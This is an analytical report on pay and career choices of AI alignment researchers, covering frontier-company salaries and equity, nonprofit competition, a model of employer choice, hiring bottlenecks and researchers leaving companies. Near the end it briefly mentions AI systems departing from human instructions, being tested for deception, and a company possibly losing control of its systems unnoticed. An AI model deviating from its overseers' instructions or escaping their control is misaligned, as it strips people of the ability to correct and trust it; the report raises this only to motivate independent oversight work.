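Moving from training to a company job raises pay much more for some people than for others. Someone who goes from Anthropic's fellowship to the bottom of its Alignment Science pay range earns about 75% more in cash. Cash pay for the same job is almost six times a MATS stipend and nearly nine times a typical PhD stipend.

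Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, can compete with these offers only on salary, the work itself, and the independence that comes with it.

### Star packages and ordinary offers

News about AI pay tends to feature packages that almost nobody gets. AlgeriaTech's *The AI Premium Is Real*, a secondhand summary, repeats reports that Meta offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years. That is $75 million a year, more than 20 times the top 1% threshold in the Census data, even after adjusting for inflation. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year. Leaving that early normally means giving up most of the equity, so the reported figure may be several times what the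 researcher received.

Ordinary offers are far smaller, though still high. AlgeriaTech reports median total compensation of $472,000 at Anthropic and more than $860,000 at OpenAI. For software engineers alone, the medians are $555,000 at OpenAI, $288,000 at Google, $215,000 at Microsoft and about $190,000 across the United States. These figures are useful as rough levels, but OpenAI may hire more senior people than Microsoft does, which would exaggerate the difference in pay between the companies.

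Pay seems to depend more on the employer than on the specialty. AI Tech Connect's *The headline numbers for 2026* reports, from Levels.fyi data for the third quarter of 2025, that AI engineers at "staff" level, a senior grade, earned 18.7% more than other engineers at that level, up from 15.8% in 2024. The median software engineer at OpenAI earned almost twice as much as the median at Google. An alignment researcher with strong engineering skills would therefore gain much more by joining a frontier AI company than by moving into AI work at an ordinary firm. The 18.7% premium applies only to senior engineers, so it doesn't show whether the premium also grew for people starting out.

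Averages are a poor guide to typical pay, even when they come from official accounts. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir calculates that this is about $107,000 a month per worker, or $1.28 million a year. That is more than two and a half times the highest salary in the Alignment Science range, so most of the cost is presumably equity, and people with very large grants raise the average.

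OpenAI's average pay is also well above its median. Equity alone reportedly averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, well above the reported median for salary, bonus and equity together. A candidate who expects the average will probably be disappointed, and a nonprofit that tries to match it is offering far more than it needs to for most of the people it wants to hire.

### How equity can multiply or disappear

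An equity offer usually states a number of shares or a dollar value, which the employee earns, or "vests", over about four years. Under a common schedule, 25% vests after one year and the rest vests monthly or quarterly. Someone who leaves after 11 months gets no equity, and someone who leaves after two years gets half.

The two main kinds of equity are restricted stock units and options. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, so it keeps some value as long as the company does. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant, so it is worth exercising only if the share price rises above that price.

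Suppose the share price is $20 and an employee receives either 10,000 stock units or 10,000 options to buy shares at $20. If the price triples to $60, the units are worth $600,000 and the options are worth $400,000, since the employee must pay $200,000 for the shares. If the price halves, the units are worth $100,000 and the options are worth nothing. Because options are riskier, companies usually grant more of them than they would stock units.

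Even the starting value of a private company's shares is uncertain, because they don't trade every day and their price comes from the latest investment round or an outside appraisal. Investors often hold a class of shares that pays them back first if the company sells for a low price, so multiplying an employee's percentage by the company's headline valuation can overstate what the stake is worth. Employees can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale.

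Anthropic is the clearest case of employees' equity multiplying in value after they were hired. It went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at fixed prices averaging $2.91, as well as 1.1 billion other units of equity. Someone with 10,000 options at that average price could pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000, more than 28 times as much.

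*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) puts employees' total equity at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees. The typical employee has much less. Cameron cites an estimate that at most 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. If so, the median was at most slightly above $10 million, about a quarter of the average. The average may also be too high because former employees own some of the equity.

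How much someone gained depended mostly on when they joined. Your AI Reference (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation as $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion about six months later, after a new funding round. The public offering valued it at $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic priced new employees' equity at those valuations, a December hire's equity could have grown up to eightfold by the offering, and a June hire's by little more than half. The real gains per share would be smaller, because the company issued new shares during that time. Under the usual schedule, neither employee would have earned any of the equity by the offering.

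New employees can't expect the gains that early ones had. At $83 a share, Anthropic's 13.4 billion outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. (The $1.5 trillion figure presumably also counts options and other shares not yet issued.) For the price to rise another 28 times, they would have to be worth about $32 trillion, which is more than the US economy produces in a year. Tripling is easier to imagine, since Anthropic would then be worth $3.3 trillion, less than the $5 trillion-plus that Apple is already worth.

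OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion. A high valuation makes existing employees rich, but people who join now get grants priced at that valuation, so they don't benefit from the earlier growth.

Even after a public offering, employees can't sell all their shares at once. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and Fore reports that they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that the remaining restrictions end in stages over the following year. Each stage frees more shares for sale, which could push the price down before other employees can sell theirs.

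Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and closed the second at $88.30. Someone holding 10,000 shares lost almost $90,000 on paper between the two closes. Pau reports in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in Cerebras, an AI chip company that went public about six months before Anthropic, had fallen sharply by early November. Employees who kept their shares did worse than those who sold.

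Cerebras reached the stock market, but many startups never do, and their employees' options expire worthless without making the news. Anthropic is an exceptionally successful company, so a researcher choosing between a safety startup and a nonprofit should value the startup's shares at much less than Anthropic's.

Some employee shares are not pay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of employee stock that carries votes on a few matters but no right to any money.

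### One researcher with four offers

Suppose an early-career alignment researcher has an offer from each sector and plans to stay for four years. The company offers a salary of $315,000, the lowest in the two Anthropic postings, plus $600,000 in stock units that vest evenly over the four years. That comes to $465,000 a year, close to the reported median at Anthropic.

The university offers a research post at $87,000, the 2021 average. The nonprofit offers $200,000 and the government institute $150,000. The last two figures are assumptions, and real salaries vary with country and seniority. The table excludes raises, taxes, benefits and further equity.

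| Offer | Yearly salary | Four-year total, equity worthless | Four-year total, equity at grant value | Four-year total, equity tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | $315,000 | $1,260,000 | $1,860,000 | $3,060,000 |
| Nonprofit | $200,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Government institute | $150,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| University | $87,000 | $348,000 | $348,000 | $348,000 |

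For other offers, the four-year total is 4*S* + *mG*, where *S* is the yearly salary, *G* the value of the equity at the time of the grant, and *m* the factor by which the share price changes. In the table, *m* is 0, 1 or 3.

Even if its shares become worthless, the company pays the most over four years, with $460,000 more than the nonprofit and more than three and a half times as much as the university. If the share price triples, the company pays almost four times as much as the nonprofit, and nearly 60% of that pay comes from equity.

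To match the company, the nonprofit would have to pay $315,000 a year if the equity became worthless, $465,000 if it kept its value and $765,000 if it tripled. The nonprofit has to set its salary before anyone knows what the equity will be worth. A candidate who expects the equity to triple will find the same nonprofit offer much less attractive than a cautious candidate will, even if both care equally about money.

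The equity is probably worth less to most people than its grant value, because they can't spend it for years and their job and savings would both depend on the same company. Someone with debts or a family to support may care more about the salary column than the possible totals.

The comparison also depends on what the researcher plans to do with the money. A Future of Life Institute fellow who honored the pledge to give away half of this pay would keep $930,000 before tax if the equity held its value, $130,000 more than the nonprofit pays. If the equity became worthless, the fellow would keep $630,000, or $170,000 less than at the nonprofit. But for someone who wants to donate, high pay can be a reason to take the company job. Anthropic's Alignment Science posting lists matching of donated equity among its benefits.

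The comparison also changes if the researcher leaves early. After two years at the company, they would have earned $630,000 in salary and half the equity, worth $300,000 at its grant value. If they left after 11 months because they disagreed with the company's safety decisions, they would have earned about $289,000 in salary and, under the common schedule, no equity. Someone who doubts they will stay a full year should compare only the salaries.

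## How much pay explains the choice of employer

Nobody has measured how strongly alignment researchers respond to pay. The best evidence comes from scientists in other fields and from computer scientists in general. In the example with four offers, a researcher who chose the nonprofit over the company would give up about $265,000 a year if the equity held its value, but many researchers never get both offers. For junior alignment researchers, a shortage of suitable openings may matter as much as pay.

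### What scientists give up for the work they want

A compensating differential is the pay a worker gives up for a job that is better in other ways, or the extra pay a worker gets for a job that is worse. If researchers value independence, a nonprofit that offers more of it can hire them for less. A frontier AI company may have to pay more to hire researchers who think it is making the world more dangerous.

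Comparing the salaries of people in different jobs is a poor way to measure how much pay explains their choice of employer. Suppose a strong biologist can earn $130,000 at a firm that keeps its research secret or $110,000 at one that lets its scientists publish. A weaker biologist can earn $75,000 or $60,000 at the same two firms. If the strong biologist joins the firm that allows publishing and the weaker one joins the secretive firm, the publishing job seems to pay $35,000 more, although the strong biologist gave up $20,000 to take it.

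In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, Stern (2004) avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person, using data on postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had more than one offer. Among each person's offers, the jobs that gave more room for science, such as publishing results, tended to pay less. This was also true when Stern left out academic jobs, but the result depended on comparing offers within each person.

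The pay gap between Anthropic and a typical nonprofit doesn't by itself measure the compensating differential, which is the pay people give up for a nicer job, because the two may hire different people. Even a correct estimate of the differential wouldn't show how many people would switch employers if pay changed, which is what a funder thinking about nonprofit salaries needs to know.

How much pay explains the choice of employer depends on how much people's preferences differ. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms with different rules on publishing. The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden. A firm that keeps its results secret can hire those scientists without paying much extra, even if the average scientist would want a large premium.

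*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) found the same spread in a larger survey of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry, over a third would give up publishing without extra pay, while others would refuse to at almost any salary. If alignment researchers vary as much in how they value independence, a moderate pay rise would change the minds of only those between these extremes.

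Candidates who considered themselves very able, or who trained at top institutions, expected higher pay than others even when they could publish, and they also wanted more money to give up publishing. A nonprofit that offers a lot of freedom may therefore still have to pay a lot for the strongest researchers.

Researchers seem to form preferences between academia and industry before anyone makes them an offer. *A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) surveyed over 400 science and engineering PhD students and found that those who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources. They also had a weaker "taste for science", meaning the desire for independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research. *The declining interest in an academic career* (Roach and Sauermann, 2017) followed PhD students at 39 American universities. Over the course of the PhD, 55% stayed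 interested in an academic career, 25% lost interest entirely and 15% had never been interested.

Early preferences also predicted where people went. *Academia or Industry* (Roach and Sauermann, 2024) surveyed more than 3,000 doctoral students and followed up when they had full-time jobs. In the preliminary results, stated preferences, not ability, explained who went into industry instead of a tenure-track post (one that can become permanent). Among those who stayed in academia, ability predicted who got the tenure-track posts.

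Pay could still explain part of the choice, because a student may prefer industry partly for the salary. Some of its effect seems to come years before a job offer, when people decide what to study and which employers to consider. A pay rise at a nonprofit could therefore take years to have its full effect.

AI researchers in particular have said that factors other than pay matter a lot to them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, surveyed 254 people who had recently finished AI PhDs at leading American universities. Between 64% and 70% called each of opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenge and control over their research extremely important. Three quarters would consider an academic job and 68% a job at a large company, but only 31% would consider government. The survey predates today's pay packages, so it is better evidence of what AI researchers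 wanted then than of how they would respond to an Anthropic offer now. People may also understate the importance of money when asked about their motives.

### A simple model of the choice

A simple formula separates the effect of pay from everything else. For someone with an offer from a company and another from a nonprofit, the probability of choosing the company is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* · ln *r*))).

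Here *r* is the company's pay divided by the nonprofit's, *a* is how much everything except pay favors the company, and *b* is how strongly people respond to pay. If both jobs pay the same, ln *r* is zero and only *a* matters, so a negative *a* means most people would choose the nonprofit.

With *a* = −0.7, a third of people choose the company when pay is equal, so the odds are about 1 to 2. The pay gap multiplies those odds by *r* to the power *b*. If the company pays three times as much and *b* is 1, the odds triple to about 3 to 2, and 60% choose the company. If *b* is only 0.3, the same gap multiplies the odds by 1.4, and 41% choose the company.

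| Company pay relative to nonprofit pay | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 36% | 43% |
| 3 times | 33% | 41% | 60% |
| 6 times | 33% | 46% | 75% |

These values of *a* and *b* are only examples, since nobody has measured *b* for alignment researchers. Narrowing the pay gap from 3 times to 1.5 times would cut the company's share by 17 percentage points if *b* is 1, but by only 5 if *b* is 0.3.

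The pay ratios in the table are realistic. In early 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS estimated on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the nonprofit METR paid more than $300,000 for most roles, while research scientists at FAR AI earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000. A company offer worth $465,000 a year is about 1.5 times the METR figure and 2.7 to 4.7 times the FAR AI figures. Kidd was speaking from memory and thought FAR AI might have raised its pay since.

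We can't work out the effect of pay from the share of people at companies alone, because many combinations of *a* and *b* produce the same share. Suppose companies pay three times as much and 41% of people choose them. If pay has no effect, 41% would choose companies at equal pay too. If *b* is 1, only 19% would, and the pay gap has more than doubled the companies' share. The 22% to 42% of MATS alumni at companies is compatible with either explanation.

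The formula also assumes that everyone has both offers. If only half of a group could get a company job and 60% of that half took it, 30% of the group would work at companies. Someone who ignored the missing offers would conclude that most of the group preferred nonprofits.

### How companies recruit at an AI conference

The best evidence on who gets company jobs covers computer scientists in general. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched authors at 89 computer science conferences with online career profiles to get job histories for 150,000 people who had published between 2000 and 2023.

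Among those with PhDs, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from 61% for the class of 2005 to 47% for the class of 2020, and the share in tenure-track posts fell from 26% to 15%. The share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, which owns Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. This last share excludes people who joined OpenAI or Anthropic.

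Among researchers at other companies, those who published an AI paper were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to join one of these six firms the next year, or roughly twice as likely as usual. But people who already want a job at Google may choose to write AI papers, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the papers got them hired.

To test whether they did, the team used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the top three AI conferences, which publishes all submissions, including rejected ones, and their referees' reports. Three or four referees rate most papers from 1 to 10, and an editor decides whether to accept each paper. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers with an average above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Between those scores, the decision depended partly on luck. When another leading AI conference had some papers reviewed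 twice in 2014, the second editor rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. The main comparison included only those who had not worked at any of the six firms the year before. Accepted authors still differed from rejected ones (their papers had a typical rating of 6.3, compared with 4.0), so the team gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones, until the two groups matched on average in typical rating, age, gender, education, publications and past jobs. They then compared how each group's employment changed after the conference.

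Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six firms by about three percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The team summarizes the effect as 2 to 6 points. It was largest for students and postdocs, rising from 1.8 points in the year of the conference to 9.4 points three years later, and was about two points for other academics. Even after weighting to match the two groups, the rejected authors' average rating was 0.38 points lower, so a small part of the effect may come from better papers.

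Acceptance would have made little difference if anyone who wanted a job at Google could have had one. It did make a difference, which suggests that some rejected authors would have joined these firms if the firms had noticed them or thought more highly of their work. Acceptance can also give authors the confidence to apply, but the pattern among the conference's sponsors points to active recruiting.

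Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth and a chance to meet authors. Within a year, students and postdocs with accepted papers were about one percentage point more likely to work for a sponsor outside the six large firms. There was no such increase for companies that sponsored only in the year before or after. The effect is small, but a general preference for industry does not easily explain it, since that should have helped the other companies too.

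None of this measures the effect of pay. Miserocchi and colleagues had no salary data, and acceptance at ICLR mainly changed who got a company offer, not what Google paid compared with a university. Researchers who took an offer might have wanted the salary, the computing power or the colleagues. The study would have produced the same kind of result if companies paid no more than universities but had otherwise better jobs and hired selectively.

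The difference between where men and women went also suggests that more than pay is involved, since industry generally pays both more than universities do. Among students and postdocs, acceptance gave men a lasting increase in jobs at the six firms but no increase in tenure-track posts. Women became about seven percentage points more likely to have a tenure-track post one or two years later, with no lasting increase in jobs at the firms. Universities may have been trying harder to hire women, or the women may have preferred academic work.

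### Too few openings and supervisors

In the 23 interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025, alignment organizations valued having worked with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, more than publications or credentials. They considered ordinary academic references nearly useless because professors praise all their students.

The shortage of supervisors explains much of employers' caution about hiring junior researchers. Each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Some employers also thought a three-month fellowship was too short to show who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision.

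Fellows may also be unable to get some engineering jobs at frontier AI companies, however much the jobs pay. MATS Research distinguishes the engineers, who build new ideas into products without making the products worse at other tasks, from the safety researchers, who test those ideas. Companies fill many of the engineering jobs from existing staff, who already know the systems, and outsiders can't easily learn the work.

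Headcount limits also kept some large organizations from hiring even when they had the capacity. When the number of vacancies is fixed, higher pay changes who is hired but not how many. If a company with ten safety jobs raises pay and gets 100 applicants instead of 60, it still hires ten. It may get stronger people, or people who care more about money, but other employers lose the same number of researchers to it.

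The result is different if the company will hire anyone who is good enough. If one applicant in five meets its standard, the rise from 60 applicants to 100 increases the number of hires from 12 to 20, so higher pay does move more people into companies.

Both situations seem to exist in alignment. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers have money and open jobs but can't find enough people who meet their standard. Kidd also said that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size each year, so its number of jobs was not fixed. While the team grows that fast, pay could affect how many strong researchers join Anthropic but have little effect on weaker candidates who have no job offers.

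Competition for entry-level jobs is probably getting worse. Kidd cited an estimate that the number of people in AI safety grows about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%. If both trends continued for three years, there would be 40% to 150% more applicants for each place in the field. This is only a rough guide, because many of those applicants would never have joined the field and some apply more than once. But it fits what happened to MATS's spring 2024 extension group, most of whom wanted jobs at frontier AI companies and didn't get them.

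The interview evidence is limited because MATS Research chose the organizations itself and describes the results as a synthesis of impressions. Employers may also find it easier to say that candidates aren't good enough than to admit that their offers are too low.

The shortage of supervisors may itself be partly due to pay, since companies pay senior researchers several times as much as nonprofits do. If a nonprofit loses a senior researcher who supervised four juniors, it may have to stop hiring juniors, and the next four candidates will go elsewhere. Company pay could then affect where junior researchers work even if none of them chose a job for the money. Nobody has studied how often this happens, but the possibility means that evidence of too few openings doesn't count entirely against pay as an explanation.

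### Access to models and belief in the work

There seems to be no public survey from 2025 or 2026 on why safety researchers took or refused company jobs. The available evidence is mostly career advice, essays and a few remarks by individuals.

Some researchers may join a company to use its models. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours argues in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024) that staff can have stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than outsiders. This fits the finding that PhD students who prefer industry care more about resources. Joining a company may be the only way to study its models before release.

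Computing power seems to be less of a constraint for beginners. MATS budgets up to $12,000 of computing for each fellow, and Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that most use far less and hardly anyone runs short. But fellows have only a few months and may choose projects that fit the budget. Their experience is weak evidence about a senior researcher who wants to train large models or change how a company trains them. To hire that researcher, a nonprofit would have to offer much more than a matching salary.

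Researchers also disagree about whether working inside an AI company makes AI safer. 80,000 Hours argues that some safety roles there are among the most useful jobs available, but that most other roles speed up dangerous technology. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against taking even the safety roles. It says the companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that anyone who plans to do only safety work there misunderstands their priorities. Someone who agrees with the essay would refuse the job at almost any salary, while someone who thinks safety work matters most inside the companies might take it for less pay.

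In the choice model, these beliefs can raise or lower *a*. If they are strong on both sides, pay will have little effect on most people, because few are close to undecided. For the same reason, a small premium would change nothing for scientists who either don't care about publishing or refuse to give it up.

Career prospects are another reason to join a company. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher who took such a job, describes former employees of frontier companies as having strong prospects and little trouble raising money for startups, but warns that an AI disaster could damage the reputations of the companies and their staff. Better prospects often lead to higher pay later, so this reason isn't completely separate from money. The same applies when a researcher accepts a low nonprofit salary now to get a company job in two years.

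One of the few direct statements of motive comes from the MATS alumnus who planned to pause a PhD and join Anthropic. This person hoped to contribute to alignment work, influence safety policies and learn from research on frontier models, and also mentioned career capital and savings. The statement doesn't show whether the alumnus would have joined for half the salary.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that new employees are joining for the money and not the mission, according to an Axios report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*. The company's interviews reportedly test whether candidates take the dangers of AI seriously enough. This could keep out some people who care only about pay, but it also gives every candidate a reason to hide an interest in money.

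The same article describes well-known researchers who keep changing companies despite enormous pay. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left for OpenAI, and several people whom Meta had recruited at great expense left soon afterwards. But most moved to companies that also pay extremely well, so their moves are poor evidence that a researcher would leave OpenAI for a nonprofit at a fifth of the pay.

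### Visas and job security

Many of the MATS extension participants mentioned visas or location, which can decide a choice that looks like a preference. In CSET's survey, international PhDs considered both immigration and salary more often than American citizens did. A foreign researcher who joins a large company may therefore want the money, need an employer that can handle a visa application, or both, and we can't distinguish these reasons by counting how many researchers work for each employer.

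Limits on where researchers can work can also lead them away from companies. A researcher who can't move to San Francisco may be able to work for a government institute or a university at home. Training programs could find out how much this matters by asking alumni which countries they can work in and which employers offered to sponsor their visas.

Job security matters especially to independent researchers living on grants. One MATS alumnus applied for years to safety jobs that fit their constraints, then tried working on short-term grants and found it too stressful. Someone in that position might accept a company job because it is permanent, and might be just as happy with a permanent nonprofit job that paid much less.

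One comment can't show how common this is, but it illustrates why independent researchers and nonprofit staff should be separated when estimating the effect of pay. Moving from a six-month grant to a company changes both income and security, while moving from a well-funded nonprofit may change mostly income. Company jobs aren't perfectly secure either, since a company can close a safety team.

### Whether alignment researchers care less about pay

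The most quoted sign that alignment researchers care less about money is that 30% of early MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. At the summer 2023 rate of $4,800 a month, they would have given up roughly $11,000 to $13,000 over a program of 10 to 12 weeks.

But going a few months without a stipend is very different from accepting a lower salary for a whole career. A program can lead to a well-paid job, so even someone who cares only about money might attend unpaid. A person who gave up $13,000 and then earned $350,000 at Anthropic instead of $200,000 elsewhere would recover the loss in about a month. The answers were also hypothetical, and the other 70% didn't say they would attend without a stipend.

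Alumni's views on what made the program valuable are more informative about their motives, though not about pay. Of the respondents, 82% said their peers had been the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. A job with good colleagues and an experienced supervisor should therefore appeal to them. Both nonprofits and Anthropic, which employs some of the mentors, can offer that.

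If safety researchers wanted alignment work badly enough to accept lower pay, a company could pay them less than its other researchers. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that frontier companies have no such "safety tax", although nonprofits do pay less. This is only weak evidence that alignment researchers value money as much as their colleagues do, because the companies may use one pay scale for everyone or have to match what safety researchers could earn in capabilities work.

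Some nonprofits evidently believe that pay matters, since METR wouldn't offer more than $300,000 if it thought it could easily hire the same people for half as much. METR may be wrong, or it may need that salary only for a few senior candidates. Comparing how often candidates accept offers from METR and FAR AI wouldn't show how much pay matters, because the two organizations do different work and may want different people.

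Evidence on AI researchers in general doesn't show how much pay explains their choice of employer either. Academics who moved to industry had a 63% relative gain in earnings, but that figure doesn't show how many would have stayed in academia if it had paid more. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) suggests that pay packages for star researchers, like Meta's, might lead experts on modest salaries to reconsider their careers. That is plausible, but most of those experts would still be choosing between ordinary offers.

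*b* seems unlikely to be zero, because money matters to most workers and at least one alumnus listed savings as a reason to join Anthropic. But there is no good basis for choosing between a weak effect of 0.3 and a strong one of 1. Anyone who claims that pay explains most moves to companies, or that it hardly matters to people this committed, is guessing at *b*.

### How to measure the effect of pay

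The easiest way to measure how much pay explains the choice of employer would be to record each researcher's competing offers, as Stern did for biologists, and which offer they accepted. The 2024 MATS survey came fairly close. It found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. But the published results don't show how many people had two offers or what the jobs paid.

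A program could ask its alumni to report every offer when it arrives, including the salary, equity, location, length of contract, supervisor and access to models. It should record the first version of each offer, because people negotiate hardest with the employer they already prefer. Otherwise, higher pay could appear to have attracted candidates when the employer raised its offer only because they had already decided to join and asked for more.

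Around 200 people with both a company and a nonprofit offer would probably be enough to distinguish a *b* of 0.3 from a *b* of 1, as long as the pay ratios varied widely, for example from 1.5 to 4. If one in ten MATS fellows had both offers, finding 200 through MATS alone would take almost seven years, so several programs would have to share their data. The result would apply only to people who had applied to both kinds of employer, not to those who never consider companies or who rule out nonprofits because of the pay.

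A staggered pay rise at nonprofits would be a stronger test. A funder could offer a dozen nonprofits the money to raise salaries by half, and draw lots to decide which start now and which start six months or a year later. Comparing the nonprofits that had raised pay with those still waiting would show whether higher pay led more candidates to accept offers and fewer staff to leave for companies. Without the random order, nonprofits that were already growing or losing staff might raise pay first, which would bias the comparison.

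The number of jobs would have to stay the same during the test, because if the grants also paid for new jobs, nonprofits would hire more people even if nobody cared about the higher salaries. The funder would also need to find out where people who declined had gone, since a nonprofit that hires someone from another nonprofit hasn't drawn anyone away from a company.

The main difficulty is that the field is small. Detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 60% to 75% would take about 300 job offers, or five years of data if each of the 12 nonprofits made five offers a year. Including applications and resignations would give useful results sooner. Recording competing offers would show whether the people who accepted had turned down a company.

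## What happens after researchers join AI companies

Researchers who join AI companies may stay in alignment, switch to capabilities work, leave for another kind of employer or start their own organization. A count of first jobs doesn't capture these later choices. Several safety staff left frontier AI companies in 2026 and publicly explained why, but their departures don't show what proportion of staff leave. Employees have a reason to stay while they are still earning their equity, though selling shares they already own can pay for years of independent work.

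### Staying at a company and staying in the field

Tracking a researcher's career means recording their employer, team and main project at regular intervals, such as once a year. Two retention rates matter, the share of researchers who stay at the company and the share who stay in alignment research. Suppose 100 alignment researchers join AI companies. Three years later, 60 do alignment research at the same company, 10 do capabilities work there, 15 do alignment research elsewhere and 15 have left both the company and the field. The company retention rate is 70%, and the field retention rate is 75%. An employer would count the ten who switched to capabilities work as retained, but a funder of alignment research would count them as lost.

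Retention figures for a company's whole staff are a poor substitute for figures on alignment researchers, because most employees don't work on safety and may stay for other reasons. According to Fortune (2025), engineers are drawn to Anthropic partly by flexible work, clear career paths and the popularity of its Claude models, as well as by its commitment to safety.

Concern about AI risk doesn't reliably lead people to leave AI companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The article mentions only "several" researchers who had publicly resigned with warnings over the previous few years. Others may have left quietly, but most people who share these worries evidently keep their jobs,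 at least for a while.

### Moves into capabilities work

In 2026, a commenter from MATS wrote in an online discussion about training programs that eight MATS alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities. The commenter cited MATS's career data but gave no other figures. The 2025 count gives the same ratio, with 80% of alumni in safety and 10% in capabilities, so the claim is probably based on that count and isn't new evidence.

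The ratio also covers all alumni, including those at nonprofits and universities. Only 22% of alumni had safety jobs at companies in 2025. If nearly all of the capabilities jobs were at companies, the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs there was about 2 to 1. The ratio may be much higher at frontier AI companies. Ryan Kidd of MATS put the share of alumni doing capabilities work at those companies at about 2%, but MATS hasn't published how many do safety work there.

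Even an accurate ratio of alumni in safety to alumni in capabilities doesn't show how often people switch. Suppose 90 alumni all start in safety, and each year 3% of those still in safety move to capabilities. The ratio is about 8 to 1 after four years and below 3 to 1 after ten. But if 80 alumni start in safety, ten start in capabilities and nobody switches, the ratio stays at 8 to 1. To tell these cases apart, a program worried about drift would need to follow the same people for several years.

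People also disagree about how much harm a move to capabilities does. The MATS commenter guessed that one new safety researcher of median ability offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, but also considered 10 plausible. The commenter reasoned that capabilities research already has far more people, so each new person matters less. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a program that adds 500 to each group increases the first by 5% and the second by 50%.

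A third commenter objected that some alignment work also speeds up capabilities, so people in safety jobs may belong partly on the capabilities side of the ratio. This is a serious problem for the calculation, because making today's models more reliable could help companies deploy stronger ones before anyone knows how to control them. In that case, the 8 to 1 ratio would overstate how much the program had helped.

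### Why job titles hide the difference

A researcher's department used to suggest what they worked on, but a reorganization can make it less informative. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president in July 2026. After a merger like this, "research at OpenAI" could describe someone who tests models for deception or someone who makes them better at coding.

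News coverage also makes it harder to count departures from alignment research. In the best-known departure of 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction. Coxon was not on a safety team. *They're 'playing with our lives'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Although the resignation was about safety, it should not be counted as a loss from alignment research.

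Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic see no inherent conflict between safety and capability, since more powerful models usually seem to follow users' intentions better. Both companies also hope that stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe. On that view, almost any improvement to a model could count as safety work, which makes the two kinds of work hard to separate. A useful career record would therefore describe each person's recent projects, and someone outside the company would classify them.

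### Researchers who left, and their reasons

Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic and left in late August 2026 to join the nonprofit METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". Benton wants to show that independent checks are possible.

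Josh Engels, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, made the same move. The two planned to investigate incidents in which AI systems depart from human instructions or intentions, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Both stayed in the field, so outside evaluation gained the researchers that the companies' safety teams lost. Two people are too few to show whether researchers who leave companies generally prefer nonprofits to universities or government institutes.

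Coxon moved to Anthropic hoping for a more cautious company, stayed four months, and then quit the industry. Nolan quotes Coxon as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first".

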